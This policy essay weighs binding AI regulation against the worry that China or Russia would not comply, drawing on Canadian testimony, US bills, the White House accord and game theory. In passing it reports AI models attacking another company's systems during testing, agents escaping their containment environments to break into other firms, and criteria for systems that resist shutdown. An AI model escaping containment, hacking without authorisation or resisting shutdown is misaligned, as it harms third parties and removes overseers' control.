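# Regulating AI before harm occurs when rival states may not comply

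## What the dispute is about

Legislators in several countries want to bind the developers of artificial intelligence (AI) by law before their systems cause serious harm, much as nuclear regulators license a reactor before it runs. The most common objection is that rival states, above all China and Russia, would not follow the same rules. Michael Barrett, a Conservative member of Canada's House of Commons, raised it on 1 December 2025 during a House committee's study of AI. He described a scenario in which Canada restricts development and signs treaties with many other countries, but Russia or China stays out. He asked whether Canada's adversaries would then press on in an arms race "while we just watch and hope that things don't get out of hand". According to the transcript, openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #20 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*, he also worried that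 a country that held back might lack the tools to defend itself against hostile states' models.

Barrett was questioning Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI safety research firm, and have ties to ControlAI, a non-profit that presses lawmakers to act on the dangers of advanced AI. Alfour's answer focused on superintelligence, which Leahy had defined that morning, in the House of Commons *Evidence* (2025), as AI that is more competent than all humans at all relevant cognitive tasks and can act beyond human control. Once such a system exists, Alfour said, "everyone loses", because the country that built it cannot control it, whether that country is Russia, China or the United States. He conceded that before that point there is "an actual race", since a country that can still steer its systems gains a great deal from stronger ones. He wanted international agreements for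 that stage. He did not address the question about defensive models.

This gives Barrett about half of what he was asking for. Alfour thinks a country loses nothing by halting work on superintelligence, even if other countries don't. But he had already told the committee that, for most of the work leading up to superintelligence, no country should "bear the economic cost of restrictions while others forge ahead".

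The other half of the answer, that a superintelligence would be useless to its owner, is weaker than it sounds. It follows partly from Leahy's definition of superintelligence, which includes loss of control, so it will not persuade someone who expects very capable systems to stay controllable. It is also hard to know where to stop. Leahy told the committee that the builders of the first superintelligent system would probably not recognise it until too late. If so, a government has to set limits earlier, on what the two men call precursors, such as large data centres or models skilled at hacking. But precursors are also valuable for ordinary economic or military purposes, and Alfour thought no country should restrict them on its own, so Barrett's objection still applies to the things a government would have to limit.

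### When to act, and with whom

The dispute mixes two choices. A government must decide whether the law should apply to AI developers before they cause harm or after, and whether to act alone or only if rival states act too.

A *rule before harm* (ex ante regulation) is a legal duty that applies before any damage is done, such as the independent audits in the FRONTIER Act, a bill now before the US Congress. A *remedy after harm* (ex post liability) is compensation or punishment once damage has occurred. The AI Agent Accountability Act, another bill, would create a right to sue the developers and operators of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, over hacking incidents. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes both bills and a third, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would apply both before and after harm. Companies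 would have to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a shutdown when a system causes certain catastrophic incidents.

Liability also has some effect before harm occurs, since a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Leahy wanted liability to fall on developers because they are better placed than users to deal with the harm. For present systems, whose failures people can still reverse, Alfour wanted strong liability for developers and regulation of dangerous uses. For systems that nobody could recall, he wanted rules on development itself.

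A *binding rule* carries legal penalties, such as a fine for skipping a required audit. The accord that six technology companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 is voluntary, so it is not binding. A *unilateral rule* is a binding rule that one state, or the European Union (EU), adopts without waiting for others. Leahy asked for one when he recommended that Canada prevent the development of superintelligence on its own soil.

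Whether to regulate before or after harm is a separate question from whether to act alone or with other states. One country can require audits by itself, and states can agree by treaty on remedies after harm, as many did for nuclear accidents in the Vienna Convention of 1963. Barrett's objection concerns the second question. It also applies to liability more than people tend to notice, because a developer may face heavy damages at home that a competitor abroad escapes. Someone who rejects audits because of China would need to explain why the same objection doesn't apply to lawsuits.

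Most of the proposals concern *frontier models*, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest ones behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. Which models qualify changes every few months, so lawmakers who need a fixed boundary often use *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. If 10,000 chips each sustain 4 × 10^14 operations a second, they exceed that threshold within 100 days, performing about 3.5 × 10^25 operations in that time.

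An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, such as R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. "Once they're there, you cannot take them back," Alfour said of such models, and a shutdown order does not affect copies people have already downloaded. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it, for example by sending an inspector to a declared data centre to see what its chips are doing. Leahy thought that data centres share some of the features that make uranium enrichment fairly easy to spot, but that openly released models do not.

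### Three kinds of non-compliance

Barrett asked about states that "don't participate in the treaty", but refusing to join is only one way a rival can fail to comply. India, for example, has never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state can also join and cheat, as the Soviet Union did when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then ran a large secret weapons programme. Or it can join and later withdraw. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, after thirty years, with the six months' notice the treaty required.

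Refusal to join, cheating and withdrawal are different problems, but people often answer a worry about one with a remedy for another. Inspectors help against cheating but not against a state that never signed. To bring in a holdout, other governments need inducements, pressure, or control over something it wants, such as advanced chips. They can also write the treaty to take effect only once certain named states have ratified it, which protects each state from being the only one bound but lets any one of them block the treaty. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has such a clause and has still not entered into force. Protection against withdrawal depends on the length of the notice period and on how much a state could build once it is free, since a country that left an AI agreement would keep its chips and engineers.

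Refusing to join an agreement and cheating on one also do different damage. A refusal is public, so the other side can plan around it from the first day. A state that cheats gains more, because its rivals hold back in the belief that it is doing the same. Under a purely unilateral rule, a rival has promised nothing and so has nothing to violate. China would be free to act as it liked, which is the situation that worried Barrett, and no amount of inspection would change that.

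### The states that matter

The United States and China build the leading AI models, so an agreement that left out either country would leave one of the two strongest developers unbound. The EU has fewer leading developers, but it already has binding rules and a large market where American and Chinese developers want to sell.

Russia has little frontier AI of its own. It matters because it has one of the world's two largest nuclear arsenals and has negotiated arms control with Washington for more than half a century. Further talks are still possible. On 8 November 2026 Trump told reporters that he might meet Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping together, with denuclearisation among the subjects, according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. Barrett's phrase "Russia and/or China" therefore combines two rather different problems. China might overtake a country that slowed down its AI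 development. Russia is much less likely to do so through its own training runs, though it can use whatever open-weight models others release.

The effect of a rule depends on which country adopts it. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal member of the committee, noted that most of the systems Canadians use come from abroad, and asked whether the witnesses wanted to halt their use or only their development in Canada. Much of the argument is about Congress because an American statute on development would reach most of the companies at the frontier, while a Canadian one would reach few.

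### Washington in December 2026

No binding federal law on frontier models had passed by 4 December 2026. On that day, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported several bills and discussion drafts, some of them bipartisan, but no clear consensus on which core ideas could enter final legislation. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also described states as acting "in the absence of comprehensive federal legislation".

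Two recent measures in Congress affect the AI industry, but neither would limit what American developers train or build. On 3 December Trump signed a law under which new data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026). Tighter curbs on Nvidia's chip sales to China were close to passing as part of the annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*). Those curbs would be binding, but they are an *export control*, a legal limit on selling a technology to another country.

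The elections of 3 November changed the prospects for federal legislation. Democrats won both chambers (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026), and the new Congress meets in January. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, so with every seat filled and every member voting, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump said in an interview before the elections that he would "become Mr. Veto", and then that "at some point we'll probably make deals".

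Trump's objection to limits is much the same as Barrett's. ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that in September he worried about losing the American lead over China, and that he accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics. After the election he softened a little. The Indian Express's *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed* quotes him telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails," provided that they did not put the country in "a deep second position" behind China. He added that China has no guardrails, but Garekar's *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (2026) describes China as pursuing AI governance of its own. On 19 November, at a summit in Shenzhen, he said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026). These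 statements leave more room for a domestic bill than for a treaty, even though Washington and Beijing agreed in September to hold talks on AI. He has not named a domestic limit that he would sign.

Part of the confusion comes from different uses of the word "superintelligence". Trump uses "Super Intelligence" as his name for AI in general, and three days after the election he said he was "100% in favor" of it, as Hindustan Times reported in *Trump vows to back US states looking to build AI-driven wealth*. Leahy uses the word for systems beyond human control. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, uses a third definition. Its criteria, in Crowell & Moring's summary, include the ability to accelerate AI research, to get into secured systems without authorisation, and to keep running when a human tries to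 shut the system down. AP notes that frontier models have already carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, so some existing systems meet at least one of those criteria. A ban using the Act's definition might therefore apply much sooner than one using Leahy's.

Supporters of regulation also disagree among themselves. The FRONTIER Act began as a joint effort by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Besides its audits, it would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". Trahan is now rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to Lau and colleagues. One point of disagreement is how far a federal law should displace state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026), the original text would bar new state duties on developers in three areas,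 including auditing and incident reporting, whereas Trahan's outline would let stricter state laws stand.

Public opinion favours some action on AI. In a September poll cited by AP, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing "too fast". An exit poll reported by Crowell & Moring found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. That figure combines people afraid of rogue models with people angry about their electricity bills, so it is weak evidence of support for audits. In mid-September Garekar judged significant safety legislation unlikely before a major incident. The Democratic majorities make that forecast less certain, but the possibility of a veto, which supported it, remains.

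### Three positions

Some politicians oppose binding limits on their country's frontier AI developers while rivals have none, because they think falling behind China would be the greater danger. Others want binding rules at home whatever rivals do, because a country's own AI systems can harm it regardless of what others build. A third group wants limits under a verified international agreement, since if only one country holds back, others can still create the same danger.

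One person can hold different positions on different limits. Alfour would have Canada halt superintelligence unilaterally but restrict dual-use precursors only by agreement. Some resistance to regulation does not depend on rivals. *Will regulating AI let China get ahead* (Phillips, 2026) also lists the arguments that Congress is too slow to regulate AI and that the fears are overblown, and both would still apply if China signed a treaty.

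Much of the remaining disagreement is about facts. Waiting for the first serious accident is at least defensible if it is likely to be one that a country can recover from, but if the harm might be irreversible, compensation would come too late. How much acting alone would disadvantage the United States depends on its *lead*, the number of months by which its best models are ahead of China's, and on how much of that time audits and tests would use up. A treaty is worth pursuing only if China and Russia might sign it and could be held to it. The best evidence on holding them to it comes from nuclear arms control, where inspectors and satellites could look for missiles and enrichment plants. It is unclear how much of that evidence applies to chips in a data centre or to a model that fits in a computer file.

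## The case against binding limits while rivals stay free

*The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* (McBride and Thierer, 2025) makes the fullest written case for leaving American AI developers free of binding limits. Keegan McBride lectures on AI and government at the Oxford Internet Institute, and Adam Thierer works at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. They argue against treaties, but most of their reasoning would also count against a domestic law that China did not match.

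Opponents of binding limits argue that AI will modernise defence and raise productivity, so the countries and firms that control it and its supply chains can expect "significant strategic advantages". The United States is ahead and China is trying to close the gap, which they compare to the superpowers' competition over technology in the Cold War. In their view, any limit slows down whoever obeys it. They cite Europe, where they say regulation has led numerous AI companies to withhold their models from consumers.

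McBride and Thierer argue that rivals will not obey binding limits, because states "cheat and fail to live up to their legal commitments" when their security or prosperity is under threat. They also don't expect anyone to catch the cheating. Inspectors can look for the scarce or bulky components that nuclear weapons need, but checking an AI system would probably require deep access to models, datasets and proprietary code, which competitors are unlikely to grant. If they are right, a limit shifts power from the country that complies to the countries that don't, and somebody still builds the dangerous systems. McBride and Thierer think it wise to talk to other governments about AI safety, but foolish for the United States to accept formally binding constraints.

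Their claim that safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" goes well beyond their evidence. Their example from AI is that China declined to sign a non-binding blueprint on military uses. But a government that planned to sign and cheat would have had no reason to refuse a document without penalties. The refusal suggests that China is hard to recruit, not that it can't be trusted to keep an agreement.

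McBride and Thierer also doubt the danger itself. According to research they cite, fears for democracy are overblown and AI is unlikely to create new chemical, biological or nuclear threats. They were writing in January 2025, a year and a half before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. That attack is little evidence about biological weapons, but it makes it harder to treat loss of control as hypothetical. They also ask who would decide what counts as "safe" and worry that limits on what AI can do would limit speech, objections that would apply even if China signed every agreement.

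### The dilemma in numbers

The argument has the structure of a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated than if both refused. McBride and Thierer do not use the term or put numbers on their case, so the payoffs below are only illustrative. Higher numbers are better, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

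| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States restrains | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| United States races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose that if China restrains its AI developers, the United States gets 3 points by doing the same and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Racing is one point better in either case, so American leaders don't need to guess what China will do. China faces the same payoffs and races as well. Each country then gets 1 point, though each would have gotten 3 if both had held back.

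With these payoffs, a unilateral rule is a mistake but a treaty is not, because both countries would prefer a payoff of 3 to a payoff of 1 if each could be sure the other would comply. Someone who also rejects treaties needs the separate claim that nobody could hold China to one. McBride and Thierer base that claim on their concerns about cheating and inspection.

The result also depends on how much danger a country creates for itself by racing. Suppose that each country that races lowers both countries' expected payoffs by *c*, through accidents or loss of control. If China shows restraint, the United States now gets 4 − *c* by racing and 3 by restraint. If China races, the United States gets 1 − 2*c* by racing and −*c* by restraint. In both cases racing is better only while *c* is below 1. Above that, a country should hold back even if its rival does not, which is roughly what Alfour told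 the Canadian committee about superintelligence. So the case against unilateral limits holds only if the catastrophic risks are small, or at least not much affected by what American developers do.

The table's result also depends on the two countries choosing only once. If they choose again every year and can see what the other did, each can threaten to race from next year on if the other races now. A country that breaks the truce then gets 4 once and 1 a year afterwards, instead of 3 a year. With these payoffs, keeping the truce is worthwhile for any country that values next year's payoff at least a third as much as this year's. The threat fails if one side can win outright in the first round, because the other can't punish it later. It also fails if neither can tell whether the other is racing.

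Finally, the table has only two options, but real rules vary in strictness. A three-week audit gives up much less of a lead than a ban on training, and it might remove a good part of the danger. Under such a rule, the one-point advantage of racing could shrink to almost nothing.

### Who has made the argument

Opponents of SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, made this argument in 2024. The bill would have held companies liable if their tools were behind "severe harm", such as an attack with a biological weapon. In an open letter, AI entrepreneurs and researchers called it "catastrophic" for innovation and warned that it would let "places like China take the lead in development of this powerful tool". Catherine Thorbecke quoted the letter in a Taipei Times column that September. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of the month.

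The letter shows people using the China objection against liability as well as against rules that apply before harm. OpenAI also opposed the bill and wanted such legislation left to Congress. Two years later, with bills before Congress, the Republican Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, warned that if lawmakers rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WBOI's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Thorbecke complained that technology companies had used this argument against regulation long before the AI boom. That history doesn't refute the objection, but people have now raised it against a state bill, a federal law and a treaty, and nobody can use it to tell a good rule from a bad one without estimating how much delay each would cause.

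President Trump first used the argument about competition with China against state-level AI rules. In November 2025 he wrote that China could "easily catch" the United States unless one federal standard replaced fifty state regimes, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Claims Overregulation Will Allow China To Beat US* (2025). He was objecting to conflicting rules, and a single federal law would have resolved that objection even if it were strict.

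By September 2026 Trump was resisting federal limits too. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for companies and governments to slow the improvement of AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Trump answered the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins", WBOI reports. On 14 September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies, and that warnings about AI destroying humanity were a "HOAX" (MeriTalk's *Trump Rejects Calls for More AI Regulation, Calls Safety Concerns a ‘Hoax’*). He told critics not to "kill the Golden Goose" and said only China was happy about what he called a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres.

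These claims don't fit together very well. If the warnings are a hoax, it doesn't matter whether China would follow the same rules. And if the government already has tremendous power over AI companies, using that power would slow them down much as a new law would. The slogan matters most for the prisoner's dilemma, because a race with a final winner has no later rounds.

Trump made further concessions on 8 November, five days after the elections, in an interview with the columnist Ross Douthat for CBS's *60 Minutes*. He accepted guardrails that would not put the country far behind China and said he would work with Democrats on AI safety. Douthat mentioned that some industry leaders put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10%. According to Lautier, in *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Trump replied that China would have the technology anyway, that the risk was less real than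 people said, and that the Justice Department could manage it. Financial Express quotes him as saying, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it."

Trump's limit depends on how much a rule would slow the United States, and many rules would pass. In the same interview he said China was a year behind, according to The Insider's *Трамп признал, что его депортационная политика оказалась слишком жесткой*, a report in Russian. If he is right, an audit lasting a few weeks would leave the United States comfortably first, while a two-year pause would not. Lautier, however, doubts that Trump would accept any guardrail once it was written, because his order of December 2025 sent the Justice Department to court against state AI laws.

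Douthat also challenged the claim that China has no guardrails, pointing out that it has those of a totalitarian state. Trump agreed that whatever Xi Jinping says is law there. He had told Fox News much the same in September, saying "President Xi is the guardrail" (Yeni Şafak, *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*). By Trump's account, then, Xi could impose limits overnight, though he might not want to.

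Other Republicans take a softer line than Trump did in September. Johnson accepted the need for "some guardrails, some safety measures" but wanted the companies to take the lead, according to an AP report carried by WSVN. Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, has said there should be rules around AI but called slowing it down an "impossible endeavor", according to MeriTalk.

### Existing law and presidential pressure

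Most people who hold this position still want developers to face some consequences. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He added that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a truly damaging cyberattack (WBOI). On this view, the risk of being sued already gives companies a reason to be careful, so Congress has no urgent need to legislate.

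Trump relies more on personal pressure. He told Douthat he had advised the head of a large AI company, whom he did not name, to prepare to go to prison. In September he cited the government's blacklisting of Anthropic as proof that guardrails existed, saying, "We shut them down fast." But Yeni Şafak notes that a federal judge had ruled the blacklisting illegal in late August. That makes it poor evidence that existing law is enough.

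The administration may already be doing something close to licensing. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a new Senate bill, the MONITOR Act, which would require government approval before a company released an advanced model, and says this would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, American developers are less free than those who make the argument about China assume. Waiting for informal approval delays a company just as waiting for a licence does, and the company has no published standard to prepare for.

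### Better models as a defence

Barrett asked what a country that held back would use to defend itself against hostile states' models, and Alfour did not answer. Opponents of limits answer that the best protection against a dangerous model is a better model. McBride and Thierer say that AI is already helping to strengthen American cyber defences and giving the country new military advantages. Trump has said that winning the race would itself help address the risks, according to the AP report that WSVN carried.

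In cybersecurity, a model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders. If American models are some months ahead, American companies can find and repair flaws before a rival's model is good enough to exploit them. A limit that used up the lead would remove that chance. In a recent example from cryptography, the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action in early December to upgrade encryption standards after disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hashim and colleagues. The White House said that the companies' discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", as quoted in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If a Chinese laboratory had made the discoveries first, it might have told only its own government.

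This seems to me the best part of the case, though it covers less than its supporters need. A head start helps only if defenders use it, and a hospital with old software may not install the fix. Biology has no equivalent of a software patch that reaches everyone in a week. A better model offers no protection when it is the attacker, as OpenAI's models were in July. The argument supports building strong models and giving them to defenders first, which is compatible with a law that makes companies test a model before they release it to everyone else.

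### The White House accord

The administration's main substitute for legislation is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Jeff Bezos and representatives of Microsoft and Palantir attended the White House gathering but are not listed as signatories in Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026).

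The signatories agreed to four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment. The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and companies must ensure that models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
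- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and oversees the repairs.

The companies will also meet to set standards and best practices. The accord creates no legal duty, but it leaves room for lawmakers to turn the four layers into legal requirements later. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump said, "I think it's morally binding." He also said it was "almost like a constitution", according to CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026).

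On 3 December the companies added some deadlines to the accord. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The White House, quoted by CNA, said they also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the January deadline.

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, oversees this work under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that in October it told AI laboratories to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton may also let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. Clayton previously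 chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises such a body for stockbrokers, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. That body can fine and expel its members, but its power comes from a federal law that requires nearly all brokers who deal with the public to join. Without a similar law, an AI company that disagreed with its self-regulator could leave and continue training.

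### Whether companies can police themselves

Senator Elizabeth Warren called self-regulation "a recipe for disaster", and many critics of the accord agree with her. In *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, Sanger (2026) points out that drug companies cannot approve their own drugs, that Boeing cannot certify its own planes, and that President Biden obtained a similar voluntary pledge from many of the same firms in 2023. Since then, AI agents have escaped the environments built to contain them and broken into other companies' systems, and the agents' developers have nearly always found out afterwards. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 pledge, told Sanger that the people who drafted it knew at the time that voluntary promises would not be enough.

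Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define safety on their own terms and face no consequences for a breach, according to Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*. Luiza Jarovsky, a specialist in AI governance, noted that the text leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that it also sets no common testing method and appoints no common auditor. Each company can therefore choose who audits the controls it designed.

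Sanger says the accord goes further than Biden's pledge in one way, by committing the companies to embed outside experts in their development work. The clauses that The Western Journal quotes mention only an external auditor or evaluator. Amodei and Altman had separately promised embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, so that promise may cover only their two companies rather than all six.

Defenders can reply that companies sometimes hold back without a law. In the week of the signing, OpenAI announced that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start". The December dates give outsiders something definite to check. A voluntary standard is also easier to change than a statute, which is useful if China suddenly catches up. Companies also have a selfish reason to keep their word, given Sacks's point about lawsuits.

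The prisoner's dilemma also applies between companies, which is a problem for this reply. A laboratory that delays a model while its competitors release theirs is in the same position as the player in the table who holds back alone. Anyone who thinks the United States would be foolish to hold back alone should not expect OpenAI or Anthropic to do it for long. A government can bind every company at once, however, while no comparable authority exists over states. According to Nautilus, Amodei has asked the US government to require every frontier company based in the country to be transparent and undergo outside audits.

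Opponents of binding limits can still answer that a rule on all American companies would end the race among them by slowing them all relative to China. That is a real drawback of a long pause. But a legal duty to carry out an audit that the six companies have already promised seems unlikely to take extra time, unless some of them do not intend to keep the promise.

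## The case for binding rules at home whatever rivals do

Cass Sunstein argues in *AI Regulation and the China Question* (2026) that the United States can bind its AI developers without waiting for China. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He published the essay on 17 September, five days after Amodei called for a slowdown. He thinks the China objection sounds convincing mainly because people talk about "regulation" in general, so he asks whether China's behaviour matters to particular kinds of regulation.

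### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein begins with air pollution from power plants. Under the common law of nuisance, people who breathe a plant's smoke can sue its owner. Nobody thinks American courts should turn them away until Chinese courts hear similar cases, because the smoke harms Americans and the lawsuits reduce it. The same goes for the Clean Air Act, which limits emissions by statute. Sunstein likes the Act, but his argument is compatible with repealing it for reasons unrelated to China.

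Greenhouse gases are a harder case, because the damage is global and other countries' emissions can outweigh American cuts. Sunstein still thinks it is probably wrong to wait for other countries. Cutting greenhouse gases also cuts pollutants that make people nearby ill, and each tonne avoided reduces climate damage a little, so Americans gain something even if no other country acts. He would count the benefits to foreigners as well, but his argument doesn't depend on them. To calculate whether the benefits exceed the costs, American agencies have used the social cost of carbon, an estimate in dollars of the damage from one more tonne of emissions.

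Sunstein notes that AI companies can already face lawsuits for libel, trespass and fraud, and prosecution for crimes such as criminal solicitation. He says it would be hard to argue that they should be exempt until China imposes similar constraints. He also imagines an AI Regulatory Commission that builds on existing law and goes somewhat beyond it, as the Federal Trade Commission does for business practices. It might protect property rights and cybersecurity. He says such a commission could be a bad idea, but mostly for reasons unrelated to what China does.

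The objection, as he reconstructs it, is that the United States would fall behind, and that regulation would achieve nothing because the same harms would arise anyway. The second claim is false for harm that a country's own developers cause at home. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, another American company, in July, and no Chinese law would have prevented that.

Sunstein takes the first claim more seriously. He concedes that a rule meant to prevent AI cyberattacks could be "very bad" if it also held back the AI that defends against them. He therefore says the commission should protect against serious domestic risks without stifling desirable innovation at home or imposing rules that endanger US interests.

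The third condition allows the objection about China to be raised again. Someone who believes that any delay could make the US lose the race will say that every rule endangers US interests, and so can accept all three conditions while rejecting every actual proposal. Sunstein's argument is still useful because it calls for estimating how much each rule would set the US back against China.

His analogy also somewhat understates how much harm can come from abroad. Most of the smoke that Americans breathe is produced in the United States, but an American criminal can download a Chinese open-weight model. A domestic rule does nothing about that model, so it reduces the danger by less than a clean air law reduces smog.

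### If the winner takes all

Matt Reardon, in a comment below Sunstein's essay, objected that AI is "very unlike" emissions. Many people in the debate assume that whoever first passes a certain threshold of capability wins everything, and they see a small chance that the same work ends in disaster for everyone. Reardon doesn't claim to know that either is true, but if they are, it makes little sense to add up small costs and benefits as one would for tonnes of carbon.

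Suppose, for illustration, that American and Chinese developers each have a 2% chance every year of losing control of a system, with catastrophic results for the whole world. The combined annual chance is just under 4%. If only the United States stops, it falls to 2%, so acting alone removes about half the danger. Emissions work the same way, so Sunstein's reasoning about them applies here too.

Suppose the danger comes from the first system to pass the threshold, and that this system has a 4% chance of escaping control no matter who builds it. If the United States stops, China builds the system a year later with the same 4% risk. The pause gains a year, which has some value if safety researchers use it well, but it also gives China whatever advantages come from building the system first.

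Nobody knows which picture is closer to the truth. The second makes a unilateral pause look like a poor bet, unless American developers are much more likely than Chinese ones to lose control. It is a much weaker argument against other rules. A requirement to report accidents, for example, would not change who passes the threshold first, except in an extremely close race. Reardon accepts that some rules are worthwhile regardless of competition. But he objects that the debate is really about rules strong enough to make people feel secure against existential risks, and that those rules restrict the work that might decide the race.

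He is right about that, and it limits how much Sunstein's argument establishes. The rules easiest to defend against the China objection are mostly not the ones that would prevent a catastrophe.

### Which rules depend on rivals

The table takes five types of rule and asks how much of each one's benefit would disappear if China did nothing similar.

| Type of rule | Benefit at home | Does the benefit depend on rivals doing the same? | Strength of the China objection |
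|---|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims get compensation, and developers have a reason to prevent harm | Hardly | Weak |
| Incident reporting | The government learns what is going wrong | No, though foreign reports would add to it | Very weak |
| Security of model weights | Theft becomes harder | No; the benefit grows when rivals are racing | Weakest of all |
| Testing before release | Developers find dangerous abilities before the public gets the model | Partly, since foreign models can reach the same users | Weak for tests that take weeks, stronger for tests that take many months |
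| Cap or pause on training | Developers do not build the most dangerous systems | Largely, since rivals can build them instead | Strong |

Liability compensates American victims even if foreign competitors escape it. It can also push innovation in a useful direction. *Regulate or Compete?*, an issue of the newsletter *Navigating AI Risks* by Simeon Campos, Henry Papadatos and a co-author, cites the limit Congress placed on credit card holders' liability for fraud in 1974. The payment networks could no longer pass those losses on to customers, so they used neural networks to spot unusual purchases, one of the technology's first commercial uses.

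*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma", in which acting too early can entrench bad policies and acting too late can leave people exposed to serious risks. Incident reports from a country's own developers help its government with that dilemma whether or not China collects any. They would also help a government that wanted to race, since it would need to know which of its models had escaped their test environments.

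Testing is an intermediate case, because it protects people from the models that are tested, but an untested foreign model with the same abilities can undo much of the benefit. If an open-weight model can already help someone break into a hospital's network, keeping a similar American model off the market for three months prevents few attacks. Testing is more useful when the American model is the first with a dangerous ability, as it often will be while the United States leads. Testing can also protect the industry. *Regulate or Compete?* points out that poorly enforced safety rules contributed to the Fukushima nuclear accident of 2011, and that the public backlash devastated Japan's nuclear industry.

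A pause is different because it is meant to keep a kind of system from existing, so it fails if a rival builds one. A unilateral ban can still make sense to someone who, like Alfour, expects such a system to be a disaster for its own builder. But that person needs to be confident about the size of the risk, while people can support incident reporting with hardly any such confidence.

### Denying rivals stolen models

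A model's weights are its trained parameters, which the developer stores as computer files. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. A laboratory that steals the files gets the finished model without the chips, electricity or months needed to train it.

Rules on securing model weights are most valuable when a rival refuses every limit, because China has more reason to steal American models if it is trying to catch up. Theft is even more serious in a winner-take-all contest, where one successful break-in could erase the lead that opponents of regulation want to protect. Anyone who takes the China objection seriously therefore has good reason to support these rules.

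Without a legal requirement, an AI company will tend to spend less on securing its models than would be best for the country, even though they are its most valuable property. The company weighs the cost of security against its own likely losses, but if a foreign army gets a model, most of the loss falls on other people. The company is especially likely to underspend if its competitors spend little.

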